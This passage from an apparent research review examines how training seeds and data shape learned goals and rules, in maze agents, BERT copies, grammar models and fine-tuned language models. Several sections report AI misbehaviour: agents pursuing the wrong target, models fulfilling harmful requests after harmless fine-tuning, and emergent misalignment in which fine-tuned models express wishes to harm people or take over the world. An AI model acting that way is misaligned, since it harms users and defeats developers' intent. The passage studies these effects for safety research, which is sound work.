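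They list about ten other oddities. Two agents seemed to ignore the blue grid. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. One agent appeared to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but its preferences were so weak that the researchers attributed the cycle to statistical noise.

Agent 439's preference is stable, since it held over 1,000 levels. It is much less certain how often training produces such an agent, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. The researchers also found the case by searching a large table of results for anything unusual, and such a search will usually turn something up. The experiment shows that rare preferences exist in this maze, but 1 in 500 is only a rough estimate of how common they are.

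### Is a preference for a colour channel a goal?

These agents have different learned goals under the behavioural definition, because they move through the maze competently but go to different objects when given the same choice.

The objection is that some of these agents are not choosing between the two objects. An agent that relies on the green grid cannot see the red line, so going to the yellow gem does not show that it prefers the gem. Two agents that rely on different grids could both be heading for whatever looks most like the training target, and differ only in what they can see.

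A score of 80% cannot show whether an agent fully prefers the gem or is blind to the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek obtained this baseline by making one object invisible, so both kinds of agent should get the same score. Scores well above 80% would be more informative, because they suggest that the agent steers around the other object. Some agents trained on a red line chose it over blue and green lines more than 80% of the time, and the researchers suggest that these agents may have mistaken the other lines for walls.

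The green-line test provides better evidence of a choice. On the channel account, the agents that went to the green line could see the yellow gem just as brightly in the green grid, so they must have distinguished the two by shape. Agent 8894 also passes this test, since its choices show that it responds to all three objects. Other agents could be checked by offering them only the less preferred object. If an agent goes straight to that object, it can see it, and its earlier choice was real.

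Another sign of a goal is consistency across many choices. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of various shapes and colours. They then offered each agent all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, 100 times each. If an agent has stable preferences, it should be possible to give every object a single score s such that

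$$P(\text{A before B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}} .$$

Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of cases, they correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often, compared with 50% for guessing. Nothing in training required the choices to be this predictable, because the agents had only ever had one object to aim for.

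The result suggests that agents do not behave haphazardly in unfamiliar mazes. It does not fully answer the objection about eyesight, because an agent that just reacts more strongly to some visual features would also rank objects consistently. Each of the 108 agents also had a different training history, so the seed alone may not explain the differences between them.

The maze experiments show that a seed can change which object a competent agent pursues. They are weaker evidence that it can change what an agent is trying to achieve, because much of the difference comes from which features the agent detects. The practical consequence for a developer may be the same, since an agent that cannot detect the intended target will competently go somewhere else. But the remedy may differ, because in this maze a developer could reduce the variation by changing how the agent receives colour, without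 changing the reward.

### The same split in rules of language

Language models can also fit the same training data in more than one way. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. All copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier added on top.

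On new examples of the kind used in training, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The table shows the accuracy of the 100 copies on five kinds of pair for which this assumption is wrong and guessing would score 50%.

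| What the pair tests | Example of a false inference | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object | The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised → The author saw the judge | 9% | 67% | 33% |
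| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge → The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The seed made a large difference for four kinds of sentence pair but almost none for the passive, where every copy used the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues report a wide spread of scores rather than two separate groups, and they suspect that repeating the pretraining with new seeds would have widened it further. They attribute the spread to the many equally attractive solutions available to the model. To reduce it, they suggest stronger inductive biases and training data that cover more kinds of sentence.

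#### Runs that commit and runs that waver

The division is sharper when the training data fit exactly two rules. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions, for example "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model can learn to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence (the linear rule) or the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English). Both rules gave the right answer for every question in training.

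The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The linear rule moves "doesn't" and produces nonsense, while the hierarchical rule moves "does". On a test made of such sentences, a model that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%.

The models also practised copying statements word for word, and Qin and colleagues varied these statements to influence which rule the models learned without revealing the answer. Some statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, which makes it useful to keep track of sentence structure. None of 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when these statements were left out, but most did when all the copied statements were of this kind.

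They then mixed the two kinds of sentence in five different proportions and trained 50 seeds on each mixture. All the models answered the familiar questions perfectly. On the test sentences, some settled on one rule, while others swung between high and low scores throughout training. To measure the swings, the researchers tested each model every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\bigl|\mathrm{Acc}_t-\mathrm{Acc}_{t-1}\bigr| .$$

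Here Acc_t is the accuracy at test t, and T is the set of tests. Every run with stable accuracy ended at 0% or 100%. The two groups were clear only after the researchers excluded the unstable runs, whose final scores fell between those values. For an unstable run, the rule the finished model follows also depends on when the developer stops training.

The variety of the data affected stability too. Qin and colleagues counted the distinct grammatical structures in the copied sentences. Models trained on fewer than 5 structures were stable but had only memorised how to treat those structures. Training on between 5 and 20 was unstable, because there were too many to memorise and too few to establish a general rule. With at least 50, the models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

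#### Two peaks

A graph of such results across seeds has two peaks. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated the question experiment with 80 seeds for each mixture of training sentences. When 10% of the sentences that favoured one rule over the other favoured the hierarchical rule, some runs scored about 0% and others 80% to 100%. Raising that percentage made the hierarchical rule more likely, but even at 100% some runs learned the linear rule.

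Model size also mattered. When 90% of the sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, the scores of three-layer models clustered around 70%, and few of these models applied either rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%. In this case, more capable models followed a rule more consistently, but the seed still determined which one.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found similar groups in a different task. They trained 270 small models to classify strings of parentheses. In training, every valid string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, while every invalid string broke both rules. A string such as ")(" separates the two rules because it has equal numbers but is not properly nested.

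For each of 18 combinations of settings, Li and colleagues combined five sets of starting weights with three data orders. Models with one layer never learned the nesting rule. Models with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the seed. Some one-layer models classified unfamiliar strings, but not familiar ones, by their first symbol alone. The researchers think this behavior was left over from an early stage of training. It appeared only in models trained without weight decay, which may normally remove such remnants.

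They could also predict which rule a model would apply by examining its internal components. Some models had components whose activity on ordinary strings tracked whether the nesting was correct, and these models usually applied the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings. A developer might therefore be able to tell runs apart before seeing a case where the two rules disagree.

These models judge strings or rearrange sentences, so they do not act to bring about an outcome the way a maze agent does. The experiments are still relevant because they involve the same underspecification, and each model competently applies whichever rule its seed led it to.

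### When the seed matters most

In the toy model with two features, chance decided the outcome mainly when the features were about equally salient. The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. The red and green grids show a yellow line equally well, and some agents trained on black backgrounds relied on the red grid while others relied on the green. Where the data or the model strongly favoured one solution, different seeds gave the same result. Qin and colleagues trained models from 50 seeds without the sentences that encourage the hierarchical rule, and none learned it. All of McCoy and colleagues' copies failed on the passive.

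This explanation could be circular. If the only evidence that two rules are close in appeal is that seeds divide between them, then closeness can't explain the division. The grammar experiments partly avoid this problem because the researchers set the mixture in advance and observed how it changed the odds of learning each rule. But the mixture is an imperfect measure of appeal, since some seeds in Zhao and colleagues' experiment learned the linear rule even when no sentence favoured it.

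Salience also depends on details a developer might not think are relevant. Langosco and colleagues' agents followed colour, while Brown and Young's agents generalised more by shape. Brown and Young used larger images, which may have made shapes easier to distinguish. A developer therefore cannot assume that the dominant cue in one environment will dominate in the next.

#### Skills that are barely within reach

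Seeds can also matter when there is only one good solution and the model can barely learn it. Zhao and colleagues showed this with a half-billion-weight model from Qwen2.5, a family of public language models, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. They replaced the model's last layers with random weights, then trained it further on different mixtures of news articles and exam questions, repeating the process 80 times for each mixture.

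When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored near zero because they did not answer in the right format. At 10%, the runs split between scores near zero and scores of at least 25%, the level achieved by guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above the guessing level. A model three times as large reached that level in every run with the 10% mixture. Chance therefore mattered most at an intermediate share of exam questions and stopped mattering as that share or the model grew.

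Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, suggest why learning becomes unreliable at such a point. They trained image generators on small black-and-white pictures that followed a hidden rule. Each picture was made up of groups of pixels, and every group had to contain an even number of pixels of one colour. A model could produce valid pictures by learning the rule or by memorising examples. Learning the rule took about 1,000 steps for groups of two pixels, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. Memorisation began later when there were more training pictures, but its timing hardly depended on the rule.

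At a group size of six, the models no longer learned the rule reliably. Wang and colleagues think this is because learning the rule takes almost as long as memorising the pictures. The models learned the rule with 4,000 or more pictures, but with 1,024 or 2,048, memorisation came first and they did not learn it at all. If two processes finish at nearly the same time, small differences between runs could plausibly decide which comes first, although these experiments do not compare seeds.

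Results of this kind also occur with larger pretrained models. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned image models to judge whether two objects in a picture were identical. Their best model was nearly perfect on unfamiliar kinds of object with four of its five seeds and much worse with the fifth. The second-best model did much worse with two of its five seeds. No other combination of model and training data behaved this way.

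Such a failure can change an agent's goal if a competing goal is available. If an agent can only just learn what a coin looks like, the agents in runs that fail may head for the wall instead.

#### The seed or the data?

Attributing all of this variation to the seed can be misleading. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) separated the effects of the seed and the data in agents trained by reinforcement learning, using eight seeds on each of three independently drawn datasets. In every setting tested, the seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. The rest came from the draw of the data and from leftover differences between runs.

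On the hardest task, 40% of runs scored around 0.09 and the other 60% around 0.80. This is only weak evidence of two peaks in the scores, because it rests on ten runs and the statistical test gave a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers varied the data. Three runs scored below 0.10 when they drew ten fresh data sets, but none of 24 runs did when they took subsets of a single batch, and the standard deviation halved from 0.36 to 0.18.

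The maze results need the same caution, because the seed there also generated the training levels. Some of the differences between agents may come from the particular mazes they trained on. If so, a developer might be able to make the runs agree by using a larger and more varied set of levels. McCoy and colleagues' copies, by contrast, all trained on the same examples and still diverged.

### What an average over seeds hides

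Researchers often report the average result of several seeds. When outcomes have two peaks, the average can describe a model that no run produces. Suppose that a share p of runs follows one rule and scores 100%, while the rest follow the other rule and score 0%. The average is p and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{p\,(1-p)} .$$

An average score of 70% can occur when 70% of runs consistently follow the first rule and the rest consistently follow another, or when every model gets about 70% of the sentences right. Zhao and colleagues' three-layer models fit the second case, while their six-layer models split between the extremes. A developer who saw only the averages could not tell whether the individual models were inconsistent or whether each was consistent but some had learned the wrong rule.

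The maze agents present the same problem. If a set of agents reaches the green line first in half of the test levels, each agent may be indifferent between the line and the gem, or equally, half of the agents may seek lines and the other half gems. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found agents of all these kinds, and could distinguish them only because they plotted every agent as a separate point.

Error bars may not reveal that runs split into two groups. Many papers show the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. If 70 of 100 runs score 100% and the other 30 score 0%, the standard deviation is about 46 points but the standard error is only 4.6. A result of 70% plus or minus 4.6 looks precise, although no run scored near 70%. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* plots its key-gathering results as a mean with a band of one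 standard error. The plots show a trend, but not whether all the agents changed a little or a few changed completely.

The standard deviation is more useful. For scores between 0% and 100%, a distribution with a single peak cannot have a standard deviation above about 33 points, so a larger value implies more than one peak. A smaller value doesn't rule out two peaks, because they may be close together or very unequal in size. With only a few runs, the estimated standard deviation is too uncertain to rely on.

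Medians and single runs can also hide differences between seeds. Tartaglini and colleagues reported the median of five seeds, which was above 95% for their best model on all three unfamiliar sets of objects. One seed did poorly, which they mention in a footnote, but the median would be the same if it had done well. A single run usually comes from the larger group of seeds, so it won't show that a smaller group exists.

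Variation between seeds can make gradual progress look sudden. Zhao and colleagues trained models of increasing size to add long numbers, with 200 seeds per size, and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped suddenly once successful runs outnumbered failed ones. A developer who trained one model at each size might conclude that the skill had appeared all at once, even though smaller models had already learned it with some seeds.

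Training loss did not reveal the division either. Across Zhao and colleagues' 80 language-model runs, training loss had a distribution with one smooth peak, while loss on the exam questions had two peaks. Those two peaks were not an artefact of marking each answer right or wrong, since loss measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer. To detect such a split, a developer has to test each run separately on cases where the candidate rules give different answers.

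## How much do language models differ between identical training runs?

Developers rarely pretrain a language model more than once because pretraining is expensive. Researchers have therefore studied the effects of the pretraining seed mostly in small models. Fine-tuning costs far less, so researchers have repeated it on much larger models too.

### Fifty pretraining runs

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to five existing Pythia runs, giving them ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run used the same code, settings and 300-billion-token collection of English documents. The seed set the starting weights and how the software shuffled the documents and joined them into training sequences.

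The runs developed in much the same way. At each size, scores on multiple-choice tests were usually close, and they improved at about the same point in training. The individual answers were less alike. The researchers compared each run's answers with those of the run with seed 0, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two runs gave the same answer, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa reached about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. On a test with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs agree on 62.5% of the questions. The researchers suspect that agreement peaked early because all the models began with the same wrong default answers. Some of the later disagreement probably comes from questions that such small models can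 only guess at, so it doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in character.

Two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million weights, were outliers. Their training loss jumped, and they finished with much lower scores than the other eight runs of that size. To find out when the problems began, van der Wal and colleagues sorted the saved checkpoints into five states using statistics of their weights. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers departed from this order long before their scores dropped, falling back to earlier states.

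This would help a developer who wanted to abandon a bad run early, but the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict the final score reliably. As in Yang and Park's experiments, the scores measure competence rather than preference.

### Gender bias across 25 runs of BERT

An older set of experiments looked at gender bias, a trait closer to a value. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT 25 times, changing only the starting weights and the data order. They then trained a system on top of each model to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested it on sentences about 60 occupations. They measured bias as a correlation across those occupations, which was high if the system tended to link "she" to jobs held mostly by women in the United States and "he" to jobs held mostly by men.

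Accuracy varied little with the pretraining seed (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of that range came from training the pronoun system, which the researchers did five times per model, but they found that the pretraining seed also contributed a lot. Choosing among these models by accuracy would have given a developer almost no control over their bias.

Sellam and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by training each model for another 50,000 steps on text with male and female pronouns randomly swapped. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and most seeds improved. Correlations for the treated models still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, so an untreated model from one seed could be less biased than a treated model from another.

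Van der Wal and colleagues also found large differences between seeds on tests of gender bias, but they attribute these to small and poorly designed tests rather than to real differences in bias. The BERT results may have a similar problem. All 25 models were tested on the same sentences, so their behavior did differ, but the models might have ranked differently on another 60 occupations.

Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 more models from scratch on the swapped text. These had an average correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.26 for the models that received the swapped text only at the end of training. The difference was convincing if the 60 occupations were the only ones of interest (p = 0.005), but not once they allowed for the choice of occupations as well as the choice of seeds (p = 0.13).

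### Do cognitive biases come from pretraining, data or chance?

People tend to prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two are the same. Language models also have such cognitive biases. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* whether these biases come from the pretrained model, the instruction data used in fine-tuning or the fine-tuning seed.

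They started with two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had fine-tuned them on different instruction data. OLMo's data set, Tulu-2, consists mainly of conversations, while T5's, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned each model on both data sets, with three seeds per combination, which gave 12 models. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

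The study measured 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to a neutral question and to one designed to trigger the bias. For anchoring, for example, the neutral version asked what share of testing equipment to assign to a project, while the other version first asked whether the share should be more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model showed the human bias and a negative score means it showed the opposite.

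#### What the seed changed

Each row of the table shows one bias in three models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed, except the last two rows, which give accuracy on the MMLU exam for comparison.

| Model and data | Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | Preferring the status quo | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | Giving more weight to bad news | −0.03 | −0.68 | 0.10 |
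| OLMo, Tulu-2 | Framing | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| T5, Flan | Favouring one's own group | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.67 |
| T5, Flan | Overvaluing what one owns | 0.34 | −0.37 | −0.51 |
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | Exam accuracy | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| T5, Flan | Exam accuracy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

These are among the largest swings, and many other biases stayed near zero with every seed. Itzhak and colleagues describe the overall effect of the seed as moderate, but for OLMo trained on Tulu-2, the typical variation between seeds is about as large as the typical bias. The standard deviation across seeds averages about 0.10 over the 32 biases, and the average size of a bias is about 0.11.

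Averaging over seeds recovers some of the original models' pattern of scores. The mean scores of three seeds correlated with those of the original fine-tuned version at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. A perfect match was unlikely because each original version was itself a single run and its developers had not used LoRA.

#### What pretraining changed

To compare pretraining with instruction data, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and asked which way of grouping the points produced tighter clusters. One of their measures was the silhouette score. If a is a model's average distance from the others in its own group and b is its average distance from those in the other group, its score is

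$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

Grouping the models by pretrained model gave an average of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Only the first was larger than chance would explain. With scores for individual scenarios instead of averages, grouping by pretrained model still gave tighter clusters than grouping by instruction data (0.066 compared with 0.034). The same pattern appeared in six models that other teams had built from Llama 2 and Mistral.

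Pretraining therefore predicts these biases better than instruction data does, but neither predicts them very well. A silhouette score of 0.104, out of a maximum of 1, means the two groups overlap heavily. Models with different pretraining were on average only 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. For instruction data, the difference was 4%.

The experiment also can't show which part of pretraining matters. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, data and size, and each is the result of a single pretraining run. Another OLMo with a new pretraining seed might have had different biases, as the 25 BERT models did. Itzhak and colleagues lacked the resources to test this. They also did not test their assumption that the fine-tuning seed changes only how a bias shows in a model's answers, not the underlying tendency.

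### Harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning

Developers usually train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this training even when the new data are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much the damage depends on the random seed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B separately on two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then gave every fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests and measured harmfulness as the share it fulfilled.

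Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, but the seed affected by how much. The widest gap between seeds came after four passes through the Dolly data, when one Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests and another 82%.

The nine-point gap probably overstates the effect of the training seed. It is the most extreme of many comparisons, and it seems to come from tests at a temperature of 0.7, where a model chooses its words partly at random and can refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. With 440 requests, this randomness alone could give five identical models scores that span four or five points. The runs still differed at a temperature of zero, where only the training seed varied.

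When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on its own answers, it stayed far less harmful than when they fine-tuned it on human-written answers to the same questions. In this experiment, the developer's choice of data largely determined whether the model became less safe, and chance affected how much less safe it became.

### Misalignment that appears on one seed and not another

Emergent misalignment is a broader change. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. When they then asked it about unrelated subjects, its answers sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, though the training data contained no such statements. If a seed could determine whether this happens, chance would have a large effect on something close to a model's goals.

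Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model separately on insecure code and on secure code, using two seeds for all but one model. They asked the models to complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Another language model rated every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 meant fully aligned. The effect is the average rating after secure code minus the average rating after insecure code, so a positive number means that the insecure code left the model less aligned than the secure code did.

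Two models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, and three with only one. The table lists these five and a sixth model whose results pointed in opposite directions.

| Model | Effect with seed 100 | Effect with seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
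| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671 billion weights) | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) |

The third, fourth and fifth models all became worse with both seeds, although Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect in these models inconsistent. Llama-3.1-70B's first seed had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9, so the difference of 0.95 between its two seeds is well within the noise of the test. The measured effect varies, but these results don't show that one run became misaligned while the other remained safe.

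Timing may explain part of the variation. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints about every five steps to find the last one without a significant effect. For the three inconsistent models, with the seed that produced misalignment, that checkpoint was at step 28, 32 or 36, and training ended at about step 40. A run that developed the same problem slightly more slowly would have finished before the effect became detectable. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest consistent model, the last checkpoint without a significant effect was at step 8 with both seeds.

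When the researchers fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became significantly misaligned. Such advice is much closer than insecure code to the test's questions about harm. The result resembles those of the grammar and maze experiments, where the seed mattered most when the data did not strongly favour one outcome.

#### Why two seeds cannot give a rate

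It is tempting to read "one seed out of two" as a 50% chance of misalignment. Suppose that a share q of all possible seeds would produce a misaligned model. The probabilities of finding misalignment with both seeds, with exactly one and with neither are

$$q^2,\qquad 2q(1-q),\qquad (1-q)^2 .$$

If q is the probability that a seed produces misalignment, exactly one of two seeds will produce it 18% of the time, whether q is 10% or 90%. After that result, a standard 95% confidence interval for q spans about 1% to 99%. If both seeds produce misalignment, q could still be as low as 16%, and if neither does, it could be as high as 84%.

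Combining the models does not solve the problem, because the counts alone can't show whether some models are vulnerable and others safe, or whether all of them face the same odds. Of the 11 models with two seeds, two showed the effect twice, three once and six never, which makes 7 cases in 22 runs. If every model had the same 32% chance on every run, the expected numbers would be about 1, 5 and 5, which are not far from those observed.

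Other evidence suggests that the models differ. The effect generally increased with model size (a correlation of 0.67), and the two models with a consistent effect both had more than 200 billion weights. But estimating a rate of about one third to within 10 percentage points would require around 85 runs of a single model.

#### Looking for a better solution

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model can learn a narrow task equally well without becoming misaligned. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate changed during training. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, and others repeatedly raised it again, which might push a model out of one solution and into another.

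They then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss L and a better alignment score S than the other. Their measure was the largest such advantage:

$$D=\max_{A,B}\,\bigl(S_A-S_B\bigr)\quad\text{where } L_A<L_B \text{ and } S_A>S_B .$$

A large D would have been a sign of a better solution. The values were small and shrank with more test questions, as one would expect if most of the advantage was noise. In general, the better a model fitted the bad advice, the more misaligned it became.

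This counts against the idea that very different outcomes are easy to reach at the same loss. It is limited evidence about the role of chance, because Zhang and colleagues compared schedules rather than seeds. They also can't tell whether all their runs reached the same solution or several solutions with the same fault.

Superficial features of the training data can also distort measurements of emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure the misalignment, and later bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, bad advice could misalign the model again, so the apparently lasting change in its values had depended on the difference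 in length. Researchers who compare seeds could similarly mistake a difference in style between two runs for a difference in values.

### Do larger models come to want the same things?

Variation between small models would be a poor guide to larger ones if models' preferences became more alike with scale. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied models' preferences using utility functions, which assign higher numbers to outcomes a model prefers. It found that current language models' preferences are surprisingly coherent, and that this coherence increases with scale.

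Models can each be coherent without agreeing with one another. A model that always prefers A to B and B to C is coherent, and so is one with the reverse order. Each of Brown and Young's maze agents ranked objects consistently, but the rankings differed between agents. Greater coherence could even make chance more important, because a coherent model would apply an accidental preference consistently across many situations.

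Agreement between different developers' models would not settle the question either. Those models learn from much of the same public text, which could give them similar preferences even if the seed still affected the result of each developer's training. A direct test would compare models that differ only in their seed, at several sizes including large ones, and measure whether their preferences become more similar as size increases.

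### How large the repeated models are

Small models supply most of the evidence on repeated runs, and the number of runs falls as the models grow.

| Source | Repeated stage | Largest model | Seeds per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellam and colleagues | Pretraining | BERT, 12 layers | 25 |
| Van der Wal and colleagues | Pretraining | 410 million weights | 10 |
| Fraser and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 7 billion weights | 5 |
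| Itzhak and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 11 billion weights | 3 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Fine-tuning | 671 billion weights | 2 |

Researchers rarely repeat training runs of large language models because each run takes so much compute. Each BERT run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Itzhak and colleagues' fine-tuning needed less compute, but each run still took five to ten days on four GPUs. Van der Wal and colleagues mention one larger pretraining experiment, in which Madaan and colleagues trained ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion weights each, but those models are not public.

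Van der Wal and colleagues found that linguistic information developed along very similar paths during training at all five model sizes they tested, which gives some reason to extrapolate from small models. However, only the largest size had failed runs, so stability did not simply improve with scale. Results on emergent misalignment are even harder to extrapolate. Training on insecure code had almost no effect on the smallest models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, so repeating the experiment on small models, though cheaper, would provide little evidence about how often such training misaligns large ones.

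## How does population-based training choose an agent's rewards?

The experiments described so far trained each model separately and compared the results afterwards. In population-based training, the models compete during training, and the competition can also change the rewards they learn from. When it does, a partly random search sets the agent's rewards, guided by the developer's definition of success.

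### Copying and altering

Every training run has settings that gradient descent does not adjust, such as the learning rate. Developers often choose them by trying many combinations and keeping the best. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed adjusting them during training instead. Their method has five steps:

1. Start several models with different random weights and settings, and train them in parallel.
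2. Score each model at regular intervals.
3. When a model has trained long enough since its last change, compare it with the others. If it is doing badly, overwrite its weights and settings with those of a better model.
4. Alter the copied settings at random, for example by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2.
5. Continue training from the copied weights. At the end, keep the model with the highest score.

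The comparison can take several forms. In one, a model in the bottom 20% copies a random model from the top 20%. In another, a model is compared with another chosen at random and copies it only if the other model's last ten scores are significantly better.

The copy inherits the trained weights unchanged, and only its settings change at random. This differs from biological evolution, where offspring do not inherit what their parents learned.

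The fitness score can also differ from the quantity that gradient descent improves. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with models that have two weights, θ₀ and θ₁. The developer wants a high score Q, but the models can train only on a stand-in, in which the settings h₀ and h₁ determine how much each weight counts:

$$Q=1.2-(\theta_0^2+\theta_1^2),\qquad \hat Q=1.2-(h_0\theta_0^2+h_1\theta_1^2).$$

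Two models start with both weights at 0.9. One has settings of 1 and 0, so training shrinks its first weight to zero and leaves the second unchanged. The other has settings of 0 and 1, so the reverse happens. If they train separately, each ends with a score of 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. If the weaker model copies the better one's weights every four steps and makes small random changes to its settings, they reach the maximum of 1.2. Most of the improvement comes from the copying, and the random changes add a little.

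Population-based training also beat random search on real tasks. On 15 levels of the 3D environment DeepMind Lab, it reached 106% of human performance with 40 agents, compared with 93% for the same number of random settings. On four Atari games, it raised performance from 147% to 181%. The Atari search also adjusted the weight of an internal reward, so it was already changing what those agents learned from.

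Copying also spreads luck, because an agent that happens to explore well early on gets a high score and other agents then copy its weights. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two of their experiments and found that all the final models in each descended from a single starting model, although several families had survived for a long time. The final agents in a population of 40 are therefore not equivalent to the results of 40 independent runs. A developer who hoped to choose among different goals at the end of training might find only closely related models.

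### A reward that differs from the purpose

Altering the rewards may seem odd if the reward is supposed to express what the developer wants. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated these as two separate functions. A fitness function F measures how well an agent's behaviour serves the designer, and a reward function r guides the agent's learning. The best reward is the one that leads to the highest fitness:

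$$r^*=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb{E}_{M}\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),M\rangle}\bigl[F(h)\bigr].$$

Here 𝓡 is the set of candidate rewards, M is an environment the agent might face, and h is the history of agent A learning from reward r in M. In nature, fitness corresponds to reproductive success, but animals learn from things like food and pain. Singh and colleagues found that, even in simple problems, many reward functions led to better results than the obvious reward for the task.

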